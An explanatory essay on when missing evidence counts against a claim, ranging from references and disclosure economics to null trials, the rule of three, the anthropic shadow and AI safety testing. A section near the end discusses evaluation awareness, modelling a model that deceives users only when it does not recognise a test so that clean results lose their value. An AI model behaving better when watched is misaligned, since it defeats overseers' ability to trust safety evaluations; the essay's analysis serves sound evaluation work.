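Sometimes a person knows the answer and chooses not to give it. If a maths teacher writes a university reference for a pupil and says only that he is punctual and neatly dressed, you will probably think less of his maths, even though punctuality is a point in his favour. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) explains this as an argument from missing evidence. The teacher would know if the pupil were good at maths and would want to say so.

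They tested this with 95 students at Cardiff University, who read a made-up application from a James Driver to study maths and rated from 0 to 100 whether he should get a place. Some then read that James was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". When the remark came from his maths teacher, the average rating fell significantly from an initial 58. When it came from a personal tutor who met James once a term, the rating did not reliably change. A third group first read the teacher's warm praise of James's mathematical ability, which brought their average to 77.5, and the remark about punctuality then raised it further.

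How much an omission should lower our estimate depends on the referee, as these made-up numbers illustrate. If the teacher had a 10% chance of not mentioning James's maths when he was good at it and a 70% chance when he was not, the omission would lower a 50% prior that he is good at maths to about 13%. For a tutor who knows little about James's maths, the chances might be 80% and 85%, and the omission would lower the prior only to about 48%.

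The researchers also asked participants to estimate these chances. Of the 62 who had read only the weak remark and gave estimates, 58 thought the omission more likely if James was not good at maths. The other four did not rate him lower, as the theory predicts. But four people are too few to test this well, and the 58 included nearly everyone in the tutor's group, whose average barely moved. The drop after the teacher's remark is better supported than the difference between the teacher's effect and the tutor's, which was significant only on a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass.

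What a silence means also depends on what the silent person would like you to believe. In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) had 325 people read dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about his government's tax reforms. Participants took his silence to mean that the reforms had not made the country richer if he was asked whether they had, and that the reforms had worsened the national debt if he was asked about that instead. Their conclusions were stronger when the politician was the finance minister, who would know the answer, rather than a junior member of the governing party, and when he was questioned in Parliament, where lying was illegal, rather than by a journalist in the street.

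Young and colleagues built a Bayesian model of these inferences, using assumptions about the politician supplied by a separate group. The model accounted for 98% of the variation in the average answers to the eight dialogues. Averages are easier to predict than individual answers, but the model got the direction right every time. So before interpreting a silence, it helps to ask what the person would have said if they had been free to say anything.

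### When proof would be cheap

Sellers nearly always want buyers to think well of their goods. Economists have used this to argue that a seller who could prove the quality of his goods but doesn't must have something to hide. Hotz and Xiao credit the argument to Grossman and Milgrom, who published it independently in 1981.

Imagine five people selling second-hand bicycles worth £20, £40, £60, £80 and £100. Each seller knows what his bicycle is worth but buyers cannot tell, and a trustworthy mechanic will certify any bicycle's value for free. If nobody gets a certificate, buyers will pay the average, £60. The sellers of the £80 and £100 bicycles can get more by proving what their bicycles are worth, so they get certificates. The other three bicycles are worth £40 on average, so the seller of the £60 one gets a certificate too. The last two are worth £30 on average, so the seller of the £40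 one also gets a certificate. Only the seller of the £20 bicycle has nothing to gain, so buyers can conclude that a bicycle without a certificate is the worst of the five.

Now suppose the mechanic charges £15. The seller of the £40 bicycle would keep £25 after paying for a certificate, but he can get £30 without one, so he doesn't buy one. A missing certificate is still bad news, but less bad. If the mechanic charges £60, even the seller of the best bicycle would keep only £40, so nobody buys a certificate and buyers can't learn anything from a missing one.

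The argument can fail even when proof is easy to provide. Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, mention research that found restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings do not disclose them, while those with slightly lower ratings do, to stand out from worse ones. The best may feel no need to prove themselves. Silence may also do sellers little harm because customers are too trusting. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. The people they withheld it from were not suspicious enough of their silence.

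Suppose two charities ask you for money, and neither has ever run a trial. One texts parents reminders of their children's vaccination appointments. It could cheaply run a trial by texting a random half of its list for a month and comparing attendance. The other trains diplomats to keep talking to each other during border crises. It cannot assign crises at random, and it might wait decades for enough of them to compare.

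Suppose the first charity had an 80% chance of publishing a good result by now if its messages work, and a 10% chance if they don't. With a prior of 50%, the lack of a result lowers the probability that the messages work to about 18%. If the corresponding chances for the second charity are 2% and 1%, then with the same prior, the probability that its training works stays very close to 50%. This isn't a reason to recommend the second charity, since a low prior would also stay low.

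The first charity might have an excuse. Unlike the bicycle sellers, who knew what they were selling, a charity that has never run a trial may not know whether its work does any good. If its donors have never asked for evidence, it may not have thought to check. In that case, the chance of a published result might be 5% if the messages work and 1% if they don't, and the lack of one would lower the probability that they work only to 49%. A donor should find out whether the charity had any reason to check. An AI developer that publishes only some of its safety tests has less of an excuse, because it has already seen the results it left out.

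### Finding no good argument

The missing evidence may be an argument rather than an observation. Someone might say there is no good reason to think that leaving a fan on overnight is dangerous, and so leave it on. In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) work out when this reasoning is legitimate. They adapt earlier work on a similar argument in physics, that a theory gains support if scientists have tried hard to find an alternative and failed.

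Let H be the claim that the fan is dangerous, and let F be the fact that you have not found a good argument for H. You do not know how many good arguments for H exist, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. Eva and Hartmann set four conditions:

- You are uncertain how many good arguments there are.
- The more there are, the more probable H is.
- The more there are, the less likely you are to have found none.
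- Once you know how many there are, whether you have found one tells you nothing further about H.

The second and third conditions allow the probabilities to stay level as the number of arguments rises. For F to count against H, there must also be two numbers of arguments, both possible, such that the larger makes H more probable and F less probable. (The 2017 manuscript prints these last two inequalities the wrong way round, which would contradict its own conditions.)

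For example, suppose there is either one good argument that the fan is dangerous or none, with equal probability. If there is one, the chance that the fan is dangerous is 80%, and if there is none it is 20%, so your prior that it is dangerous is 50%. You have thought about it long enough to have had a 60% chance of finding the argument if there was one. Finding none raises the probability that there is none from 50% to 71%, which lowers the probability that the fan is dangerous to about 37%. If you had thought for only a few seconds and had a 5% chance of finding the argument, the probability of danger would fall only to 49%.

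Eva and Hartmann raise a serious objection to their own result. You may also have found no good argument that the fan is *safe*, and by the same reasoning this counts against its being safe. They agree that considering only one of these absences ignores relevant evidence. They defend the argument only in special cases, such as the existence of green goblins. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson held that the case against goblins is usually just the lack of any reason to believe in them, so there is no second absence to consider.

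With most interventions, people can have good arguments that the intervention works and good arguments that it fails. If you have found neither for a charity's programme, it matters which you would have been more likely to come across. An enthusiast who spends his time among other enthusiasts would probably have heard every argument for the programme, but perhaps none against it.

### Why the experts said nothing

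Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, once drew a strong conclusion from what experts had not said. He describes this in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he helped to lead. In 2007 he met people who worried that a very powerful AI system might not share human values, and who supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation working on the problem. He found the idea interesting but felt unqualified to judge it. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI, and this mattered most to him. He concluded that there were probably strong arguments against its views, even if he did not know what they were.

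Karnofsky thought that any important topic was likely to have a community of experts, and that the experts on MIRI's topic had good objections to MIRI but weren't bothering to state them. He guessed that their main objection was to MIRI's assumption that advanced AI systems would be "agents", which pursue goals of their own accord. He thought they might instead be "tools", which only give people information or advice. He included this argument in a long critique of MIRI that he published in 2012.

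After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked in AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's concerns, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious, but didn't necessarily have a concrete reason to dismiss them. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose message was much like MIRI's. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, but at least one mainstream researcher, Stuart Russell, agreed that the problem was real. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher use an argument like his own about tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. After a conference on the subject in early 2015, he decided that his guess about hidden objections had been wrong.

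Karnofsky had overestimated all three parts of the detection probability. Few experts had looked at the question. He came to think that no academic field had the right expertise to answer it, so those who looked might not have found much. And some who took an interest may have kept quiet to protect their reputations.

Suppose, to use made-up numbers, he first thought experts had a 10% chance of staying silent if MIRI's arguments were sound and a 90% chance if they were not. Their silence would have lowered his probability that the arguments were sound from 50% to 10%. If he later revised those chances to 85% and 95%, the same silence would lower it only from 50% to 47%.

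He changed his general approach as well. He became less inclined to treat a lack of expert endorsements as evidence that an argument is wrong, and more willing to spend time on strange ideas that might be important. He also needed less proof than before to conclude that people had neglected an idea and not refuted it. He gave more weight to arguments that interested people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. But he remained unwilling to bet on any idea he had not investigated thoroughly. (He had also come to think that projects could succeed without good feedback loops, which made him less resistant to work on AI risk.)

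An opponent could say that Karnofsky asked too few people, and the wrong ones. His evidence came from a few interviews, friends in the technology industry and a conference on AI risk. Researchers who thought the subject silly may not have wanted to attend such a conference or spend an afternoon writing down their objections. He also had to judge whether the published criticisms were convincing, although he had turned to experts because he felt unqualified to judge. These are fair reasons to doubt how sure he could be. Still, his prediction could have come true, because a widely read book gave experts a good reason to produce any strong objection they had.

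Experts sometimes ignore an idea because they have judged it to be wrong. Physicists don't refute every perpetual motion machine they are sent, and their silence is good evidence that the machines don't work. AI researchers might likewise have had a sound intuition that MIRI's worries were misguided, without being able to say exactly why. But physicists have met the idea of perpetual motion before and can explain in a sentence why it fails. If MIRI's arguments were new to many AI researchers, their earlier silence could not have reflected a judgment about those arguments.

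His new rule is harder to defend than his new view of this case. Supporters of almost any fringe idea can say that the experts have not engaged with it, or that nobody is really an expert on it, and most of these supporters are presumably wrong. Giving more weight to what interests effective altruists is also risky, because people who find arguments about AI risk convincing are more likely to join the movement, so members' interest in those arguments is partly a result of who joined.

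Karnofsky insists on investigating before he bets, which limits the damage from a bad idea, since he would lose time on it before he lost any money. He also writes that he would not necessarily consider readers unreasonable if they kept his old view. Readers would need to know how often strange ideas that experts have ignored hold up when investigated carefully to choose between the two rules, and he describes only one such case in detail.

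## What a null result or a clean record rules out

Sometimes people have clearly looked and reported what they found. For example, researchers publish a trial in which a treatment made no clear difference, or a space agency reports that none of its launches has failed. The amount of data largely determines which possibilities such a result rules out.

A null result is a study's failure to find a statistically significant effect. By convention, a difference is significant if its P value is below 5%. The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the treatment did nothing. A study's power is the chance that it will find a significant difference if the treatment has an effect of a particular size.

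Power is the probability of detecting a real effect, and the 5% threshold sets the probability of a false alarm when there is no effect. If the prior probability of an effect is 50%, a null result should lower it to 17% when the study has 80% power, but only to 46% when it has 20% power.

Power also depends on the size of the effect. You can use bathroom scales to check whether you packed a typewriter in your suitcase, but not whether you packed a postcard. Similarly, a null result may be strong evidence against a large benefit but hardly any evidence against a small one.

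### Trials too small to find the effect

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) complained that doctors call trials "negative" when they find no significant difference. The word implies that the trial showed there was no difference, but usually the trial was too small to show this. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 such trials from the late 1970s, which found that only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments, and that trials published in 1988 were no better.

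One trial compared octreotide, a drug, with sclerotherapy, a procedure that seals veins, in patients with bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited only 100. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. But if the difference they considered worthwhile existed, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result, about the same as if there was no difference at all. The likelihood ratio of the null result was therefore about 1, so it gave doctors no evidence about whether that difference existed.

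They would have been less likely to make this mistake if they had considered the trial's confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range of effect sizes calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of studies. Roughly, it contains the effsizes compatible with the data. In the octreotide trial, the interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points, which would matter a great deal to a patient.

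Researchers have continued to mistake a null result for evidence of no effect, despite being warned against it. *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) describes a trial of removing children's adenoids to prevent ear infections. The researchers had hoped for a reduction of 25% and concluded that the operation was not effective, but their confidence interval was compatible with an absolute reduction of 18%. The trial may have given good reason to doubt the hoped-for benefit, but some parents might be glad of a smaller one.

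Counting nonsignificant small trials as evidence against a treatment can also mislead people. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots, mostly streptokinase, in people who had had a heart attack. Five found a significant effect, when about one would have been expected to by luck if the drugs had been useless. When researchers combined the data, they found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland blame the lack of significance in most of the trials for doctors' long delay in appreciating streptokinase's value.

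### Showing that there is no effect

A study can support the claim that a treatment makes no important difference, but only if the researchers test that claim directly. In an equivalence test, they choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then test whether the data rule out every larger difference in either direction. This usually means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

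A commuter has two routes to work and doesn't care about a difference of less than three minutes. Her journey times have a standard deviation of eight minutes. After ten trips on each route, the canal route has averaged one minute longer, with a 90% interval from about 5 minutes shorter to 7 minutes longer. The difference is not significant, but she can't call the routes equivalent. If the average difference is still one minute after 200 trips on each, the interval will run from about 0.3 minutes shorter to 2.3 minutes longer, and she can then say that the difference is too small to care about.

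She has to choose the equivalence margin before she sees the results. Otherwise, she could choose one so wide that almost any two routes would count as equivalent.

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. It is a likelihood ratio, but when a hypothesis covers many possible effect sizes, its likelihood is an average over them. Unlike a P value, a Bayes factor can favour the hypothesis of no effect.

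Suppose a coin lands heads 50 times in 100 flips. A fair coin would do this about 8% of the time. If the coin were biased, and every chance of heads from 0 to 100% were equally likely beforehand, the probability would be about 1%, so the Bayes factor is about 8 in favour of a fair coin. But if the rival hypothesis is that the coin lands heads 55% of the time, the same flips favour a fair coin by a factor of only 1.7. A critic who says that the data support "no effect" therefore has to say which alternative they compared it with.

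### Novices in a biology laboratory

The same methods apply to a null result about AI. Biologists and governments worry that large language models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses, because the models do well on written tests of biological knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the models help people with laboratory work.

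The study's 153 participants, recruited in the Boston area, were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but no language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their only training was in safety and, beforehand, in how to use language models. They had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

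The main outcome was whether participants completed three tasks that model the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four of the participants with language models (5.2%) and five of those without (6.6%) succeeded, and the difference was not significant.

Novices in the laboratory succeeded 0.79 times as often with AI models as without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it, so this result doesn't rule out that AI helps novices, even though it provides no evidence that it does.

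Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. A panel of biologists and skilled forecasters predicted 27% and 12%. Both predictions were far too high, and the trial is good evidence against gains of that size. The predictions implied gains of 22 and 15 percentage points, while the trial's 95% interval, by a rough calculation from the counts, runs from 9 points worse to about 6 better. But the predictions also implied that people would succeed 2.1 and 2.25 times as often with a model, and both ratios lie inside the trial's interval for the ratio. The forecasters overestimated how often novices would succeed, with or without a model, but the trial did not show that they were wrong about the ratio.

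Which of these matters depends on what you are worried about. A rise from 1% to 2% would hardly help one student hoping to complete the tasks, but if a government is worried about thousands of people attempting something dangerous, the same rise would double the number who succeed.

So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had little power. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. From a prior of 50%, a null result alone would lower the probability of a doubling to 40% and of a tripling to 22%.

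The counts are about 2.6 times as probable if the models make no difference as they are if the models double the success rate, and about 7 times as probable as they are if the models triple it. These ratios use the underlying success rate that best fits each hypothesis. But the counts are only 1.4 times as probable under no difference as under a 40% increase in the success rate, so they barely count against a modest benefit.

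Other results from the trial point towards such a benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the trial's five tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

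After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This means that, given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is in that range. (The earlier interval, for completing all three core tasks, happens to have the same upper limit.) They also estimated an 85.5% probability that language models help at all. This analysis deserves less trust than a planned one, because researchers who choose a method after seeing the results have more ways to find something. It also assumes that the five tasks are similar enough for results on each to improve the estimates for the others.

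The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models tripled novices' success under these conditions, but the effect could still be anything from a small hindrance to roughly a doubling. It provides little direct evidence about later models, which may give better advice, or about people who already know some biology and can tell when the advice is wrong.

### Records without accidents

Altman and Bland thought it usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it. They worried more about claims of safety, such as the claim that there is "no evidence" that pesticide residues in drinking water are harmful, or that chemicals in cot mattresses cause sudden infant death. They asked whether anyone could be comfortable concluding from such claims that the risk is absent or negligible.

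For some dangers, people can count how many times nothing has gone wrong. Let p be the chance of an accident each time, and suppose that it stays the same and that one occasion does not affect another. The chance of no accident in n attempts is

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

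p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the exact bound. To get a simpler one, take logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so −np ≈ −3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians use the rule of three to bound the risk of an event that has not occurred in n trials: they can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 3/n. A surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a death can be 95% confident only that the risk of death is below about 3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the rule to surgeons for n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), and credit it to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley and a colleague.

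On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Challenger had flown nine times before, and the whole shuttle fleet 24 times, all without losing a crew. The table shows how high the rate of loss could have been, given each record.

| Flights without a loss | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (Challenger) | 28% | 33% |
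| 24 (all shuttles) | 12% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The larger record is the better guide to this accident. A seal failed in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, not in the orbiter that had flown nine times, and every shuttle used boosters of the same basic type. Counting boosters instead of flights doesn't tighten the bound. The 48 boosters that had flown without a disaster give an upper bound of about 6% for each booster, but every flight used two, so the bound for a flight is again about 12%.

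NASA eventually flew the shuttles 135 times and lost two of them with their crews, a rate of about 1.5%, or one in about 70 flights. At that rate, the chance of 24 flights in a row without a loss is about 70%, so a clean record over those flights was to be expected.

Engineers had also found damage to booster seals after several earlier flights. The rule of three is based only on the number of flights without a disaster, so it is unreliable when the record also contains warning signs like these.

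Treating an upper bound as an estimate can also lead to bad decisions. If a hospital tries a new operation on 20 patients and none dies, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is 14%. If the old operation kills 5% of patients, a manager who compared the two numbers would reject the new one, even though nobody has died from it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% bounds to be cautious may backfire in this way when they feed into later decisions. It recommends putting what doctors already know into a prior and using the whole posterior distribution. For a new operation, the prior could draw on the results of similar ones.

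The bounds also become too pessimistic when people add them up, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If an engineer tests each of a machine's ten parts 300 times and none fails, the rule of three gives a bound of 1% for each part. These add up to 10% for the whole machine, but the tests support a bound of about 1% on the ten failure rates combined. If the rates added up to 10%, the chance of getting through all 3,000 tests without a failure would be practically zero.

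### The fishing net and the anthropic shadow

All of this assumes that an accident would have shown up in the record. Philosophers often use the example of a fishing net to explain what goes wrong when that assumption is false. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) imagines Sarah, who fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns little or nothing about small fish, because they would have slipped through the net. This is a selection effect, in which the way people collect evidence affects which evidence they can get.

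Some disasters might be missing from the historical record in the same way. If an asteroid had wiped out life on Earth, nobody would be here to find the crater. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people who estimate risks from past frequencies therefore systematically underestimate the risk of disasters that destroy their observers. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that would have left nobody to observe them.

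Their example is a supervolcano with a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and a 10% chance that humanity survives an eruption. Of 1,000 such planets, 500 have an eruption in one period, and people survive on 50 of these. People also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets with survivors, only 50 have had an eruption, which is 1 in 11, or about 9%. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), an earlier paper with the same model, measures this bias with an "anthropic overconfidence parameter" and warns that inferences from the past become useless when the parameter is very large.

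Thomas agrees that survivors on dangerous planets will have seen unusually few eruptions, but rejects the conclusion drawn from this. Dangerous planets have hardly any survivors, so people who have survived for a long time have good evidence that their planet isn't dangerous.

Some made-up numbers show how the two effects combine. Take a million violent planets, where the chance of an eruption in each period (P) is 1 in 2, and a million calm ones, where it is 1 in 11. On both kinds, the chance that people survive an eruption (Q) is 10%. After eleven periods, people survive on about 1,400 of the violent planets and 391,000 of the calm ones. Now suppose you are a survivor, and the rocks on your planet show exactly one eruption in those eleven periods. About 540 of the violent planets with survivors have that record, as do 38,600 of the calm ones.

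A planet with your history is about 70 times as likely to be calm as violent, even though a single eruption is more typical of survivors on violent planets (39% of them have seen exactly one) than on calm ones (10%). Someone who looked only at these percentages would wrongly conclude that the planet was probably violent. In Thomas's view, people who believe in the anthropic shadow neglect a base rate, like a doctor who considers how well a symptom fits a disease but forgets how rare the disease is.

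Thomas argues that your survival can be evidence even though you could not have observed anything else. Thomas imagines a Martian called Jill who studies Earth's history from Mars, where Earth's volcanoes can't harm her. She could have discovered that life on Earth had ended. She finds that it has not, and reasonably concludes that deadly eruptions are rare. A human with the same geological records has the same evidence about volcanoes, so Thomas thinks the human should conclude the same.

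He also has an answer to the fishing net example. If Sarah knows that someone designed her net to catch every fish in the pond, she can infer from its large holes that there are no small fish, even though she could not have caught one. The inference depends on whether facts about her net are evidence about the pond. Similarly, people can learn something about how dangerous the planet has been from the fact that they are here to study the rocks.

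This argument depends on Thomas's assumption that your confidence in an event should equal its known chance, even when the event affects how many people will ever exist. He acknowledges that theories of how to reason about one's own existence disagree about this.

However, *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, a blog post, reaches a similar conclusion from two of the leading theories. One treats you as a random observer from a universe picked according to its prior probability. The other also gives more weight to universes with more observers. In the post's example, the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing human extinction, with even odds beforehand. Both theories imply that people who find themselves alive afterwards should think the 10% figure is 90 times as likely as the 99% figure, which is the ratio of the two survival chances, 90% and 1%.

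Surviving once does little to distinguish a moderate risk of extinction from a low one. It favours a 1% chance over a 10% chance by a factor of only 1.1. A short record is therefore weak evidence even without any anthropic shadow.

Thomas also applies his argument to estimates of natural risks. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, so the rule of three puts the yearly chance of natural extinction below about 1 in 67,000. For cosmic disasters that would destroy the Earth, *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, rejects reasoning from survival and uses the late formation of the Earth instead. According to Thomas, their method gives an average of at least 2.5 billion years between such events, at 95% confidence, and reasoning directly from survival gives at least 4.5 billion. In this case, believing in the anthropic shadow changes the answer by less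 than a factor of two.

None of these long records covers dangers that people have only recently created. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If each year since then counts as a separate trial with the same risk, 77 years without a nuclear exchange do not rule out a yearly risk of nearly 4%. The record for advanced AI is far shorter, and the systems keep changing, so developers have to create their own record by testing.

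### AI safety tests that find nothing

Testers check both what a model *can* do, such as help someone make a weapon, and what it *tends* to do, such as deceive its users. In both cases, a test that finds nothing is easy to overrate.

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do the task, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, more tools or another attempt. Testers therefore usually treat the best performance they get as a lower bound on a model's capability.

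A user can succeed where a tester failed just by making more attempts. A tester who gives a model 50 attempts at a task and sees no successes can rule out only success rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is 0.5%, the model will fail all 50 attempts 78% of the time. At that rate, a user who can make 1,000 attempts and recognise a success will almost certainly get one.

The laboratory trial also shows that results can depend heavily on how people use the models. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the participants with language models never uploaded a picture to one, although the work includes judging the health of cells by eye. These participants had four hours of training in how to use the models. Hong and colleagues say that more proficient novices might have achieved more, and that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. But participants who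 used the models more heavily did no better at cell culture, so heavier use alone does not seem to be enough.

A test score is a lower bound only on the ability the test measures, which may not be the ability people fear. Language models outperform experts on some written biology tests, yet most novices who used them could not finish the laboratory work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A high score on a written test can therefore greatly overstate how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory.

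A model's failure to complete a dangerous task is evidence of safety when the test gives the model every advantage. If expert users with unlimited attempts and the best available tools can't get a model to complete a task, an ordinary criminal with the same model probably can't either. Hong and colleagues made success easier by providing the laboratory and materials and simplifying some of the work, but they chose novices and stopped after eight weeks. A developer could also use an equivalence test, stating beforehand how much extra help to an attacker would be unacceptable and running a trial large enough to exclude it. Some developers apply stricter safeguards when tests cannot rule out a danger.

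A clean test record is even weaker evidence if the model can recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A driver who slows down for speed cameras will have a clean licence however fast she drives elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

If a model deceives its users in 10% of the situations where it has the opportunity, and behaves the same way in tests, the chance of seeing no deception in 100 test scenarios is about 1 in 38,000. A clean result would therefore almost rule out such a model. But if the model recognises 90% of the scenarios as tests and never deceives anyone in those, it will deceive in only 1% of the scenarios overall and pass all 100 about 37% of the time. If it recognises every scenario, it will always pass, as an honest model would, so the likelihood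 ratio of a clean result is 1.

In that last case, a million more scenarios of the same sort would not help. The rule of three would put the rate of deception below 3 in a million, but only in situations the model recognises as tests. The rule assumes that the event is as likely in the cases you want to predict as in the record.

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better, though. A model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises the test, in which case recognition does not weaken the result as evidence. It may even behave worse, for example if it treats an obviously artificial scenario as a story and plays the villain. Evaluation awareness can therefore cause false alarms as well as misses.

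Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by making some scenarios as realistic as possible and others obviously artificial. If the model deceives people more often in the realistic ones, its clean results in the artificial ones mean little. If it behaves the same in both, that offers some reassurance, but only if it didn't recognise the realistic scenarios as tests.

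## Simple rules about evidence and why they fail

Suppose a friend has written her first novel and expects it to be a bestseller. No publisher has read it yet, but you would have doubts, because very few first novels sell well. If thirty publishers then read it and turned it down, your doubts would grow.

A lack of evidence can count against an intervention in two ways. It can lower the probability that the intervention works, as with the rejections, because supporting evidence would probably have appeared by now if it worked. Or it can leave a low starting probability unchanged, as with the unread novel.

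A critic who relies on a low presumption that a programme works has to defend a base rate, which is how often interventions of that kind work, but doesn't need to show that evidence would have appeared by now. Supporters of an untested programme often reply that nobody has looked for evidence yet. This reasonably answers a critic who thinks evidence should have appeared, but not one who points out that most programmes of this sort fail.

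### How often tested interventions work

For social programmes, the best-known base rate is the "iron law of evaluation", which the sociologist Peter Rossi (1987) set out in *The Iron Law of Evaluation and Other Metallic Rules*. It holds that the expected value of any assessment of a large social programme's net impact is zero. Rossi's "stainless steel law" adds that better-designed assessments are more likely to find no effect. If he was right, the best guess about a new programme is that it will have no net effect.

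Rossi later admitted, in *The “Iron Law of Evaluation” Reconsidered* (2003), that he had done no empirical research to support the laws and had only formed a strong impression from reading many evaluations. By then he had seen many good evaluations that found real benefits, though he still believed that most found little or no effect. He also thought most evaluations were too small or too badly designed to be credible. People therefore did not know whether many programmes were worth anything, but he pointed out that this did not mean the programmes were worthless.

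The reviewers at Straight Talk on Evidence, who have read thousands of evaluations, agree with Rossi that programmes that improve people's lives are hard to find. But their impression that most programmes fail differs from his iron law, which says that the average effect is zero. If nine programmes in ten do nothing and the tenth does a great deal of good, the average effect is well above zero.

In medicine, researchers have counted how many treatments work, but the result depends heavily on what they count. In *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, Howick, Koletsi and colleagues examined 1,567 treatments that Cochrane reviewers had compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care. They counted a treatment as a success if high-quality evidence showed a statistically significant benefit on the main outcome and the reviewers judged the treatment effective.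 Only 87, or 5.6%, met both criteria.

Only 158 of the 1,567 treatments had high-quality evidence about their main outcome, and the 87 make up 55% of those. The 87 are a small share of the total mostly because medicine rarely has good evidence, so it doesn't follow that the other 94% don't work. Many of the 1,409 treatments without high-quality evidence may work. But 55% may be too high for an ordinary new treatment, since researchers are probably more willing to pay for large trials of promising ones.

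An earlier count, *Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials*, covered 852 reviews from 2010 and 2011. The reviewers judged at least one treatment effective in 48.5% of them and found the evidence for a treatment insufficient in 58%. The groups overlap because many reviews cover several treatments, so neither figure is a success rate for treatments.

The choice of base rate makes a large difference even after a good trial. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of finding a real benefit and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If half of such treatments work, a positive result raises the probability that this one works to 94%. If one in ten works, the same result raises it only to 64%, so it makes sense to repeat the trial before relying on the result.

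A base rate is also useful only to the extent that the past cases resemble the new one. A new heart drug has many predecessors, but it is hard to say whether a new AI safety research agenda resembles a drug, a school programme or neither.

### Why a high estimate may mean little

Someone who accepts that most interventions fail might still favour an untested one because it would do so much good if it worked. They would compare options by expected value, the average of an option's possible results weighted by their probabilities. Holden Karnofsky argued in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that this goes wrong when the estimates of expected value are rough, even if they are as likely to be too low as too high.

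He compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. The website BeerAdvocate handled a similar problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each giving the site's average score of 3.66. The same method would give the new restaurant 3.97 stars and the older one 4.70.

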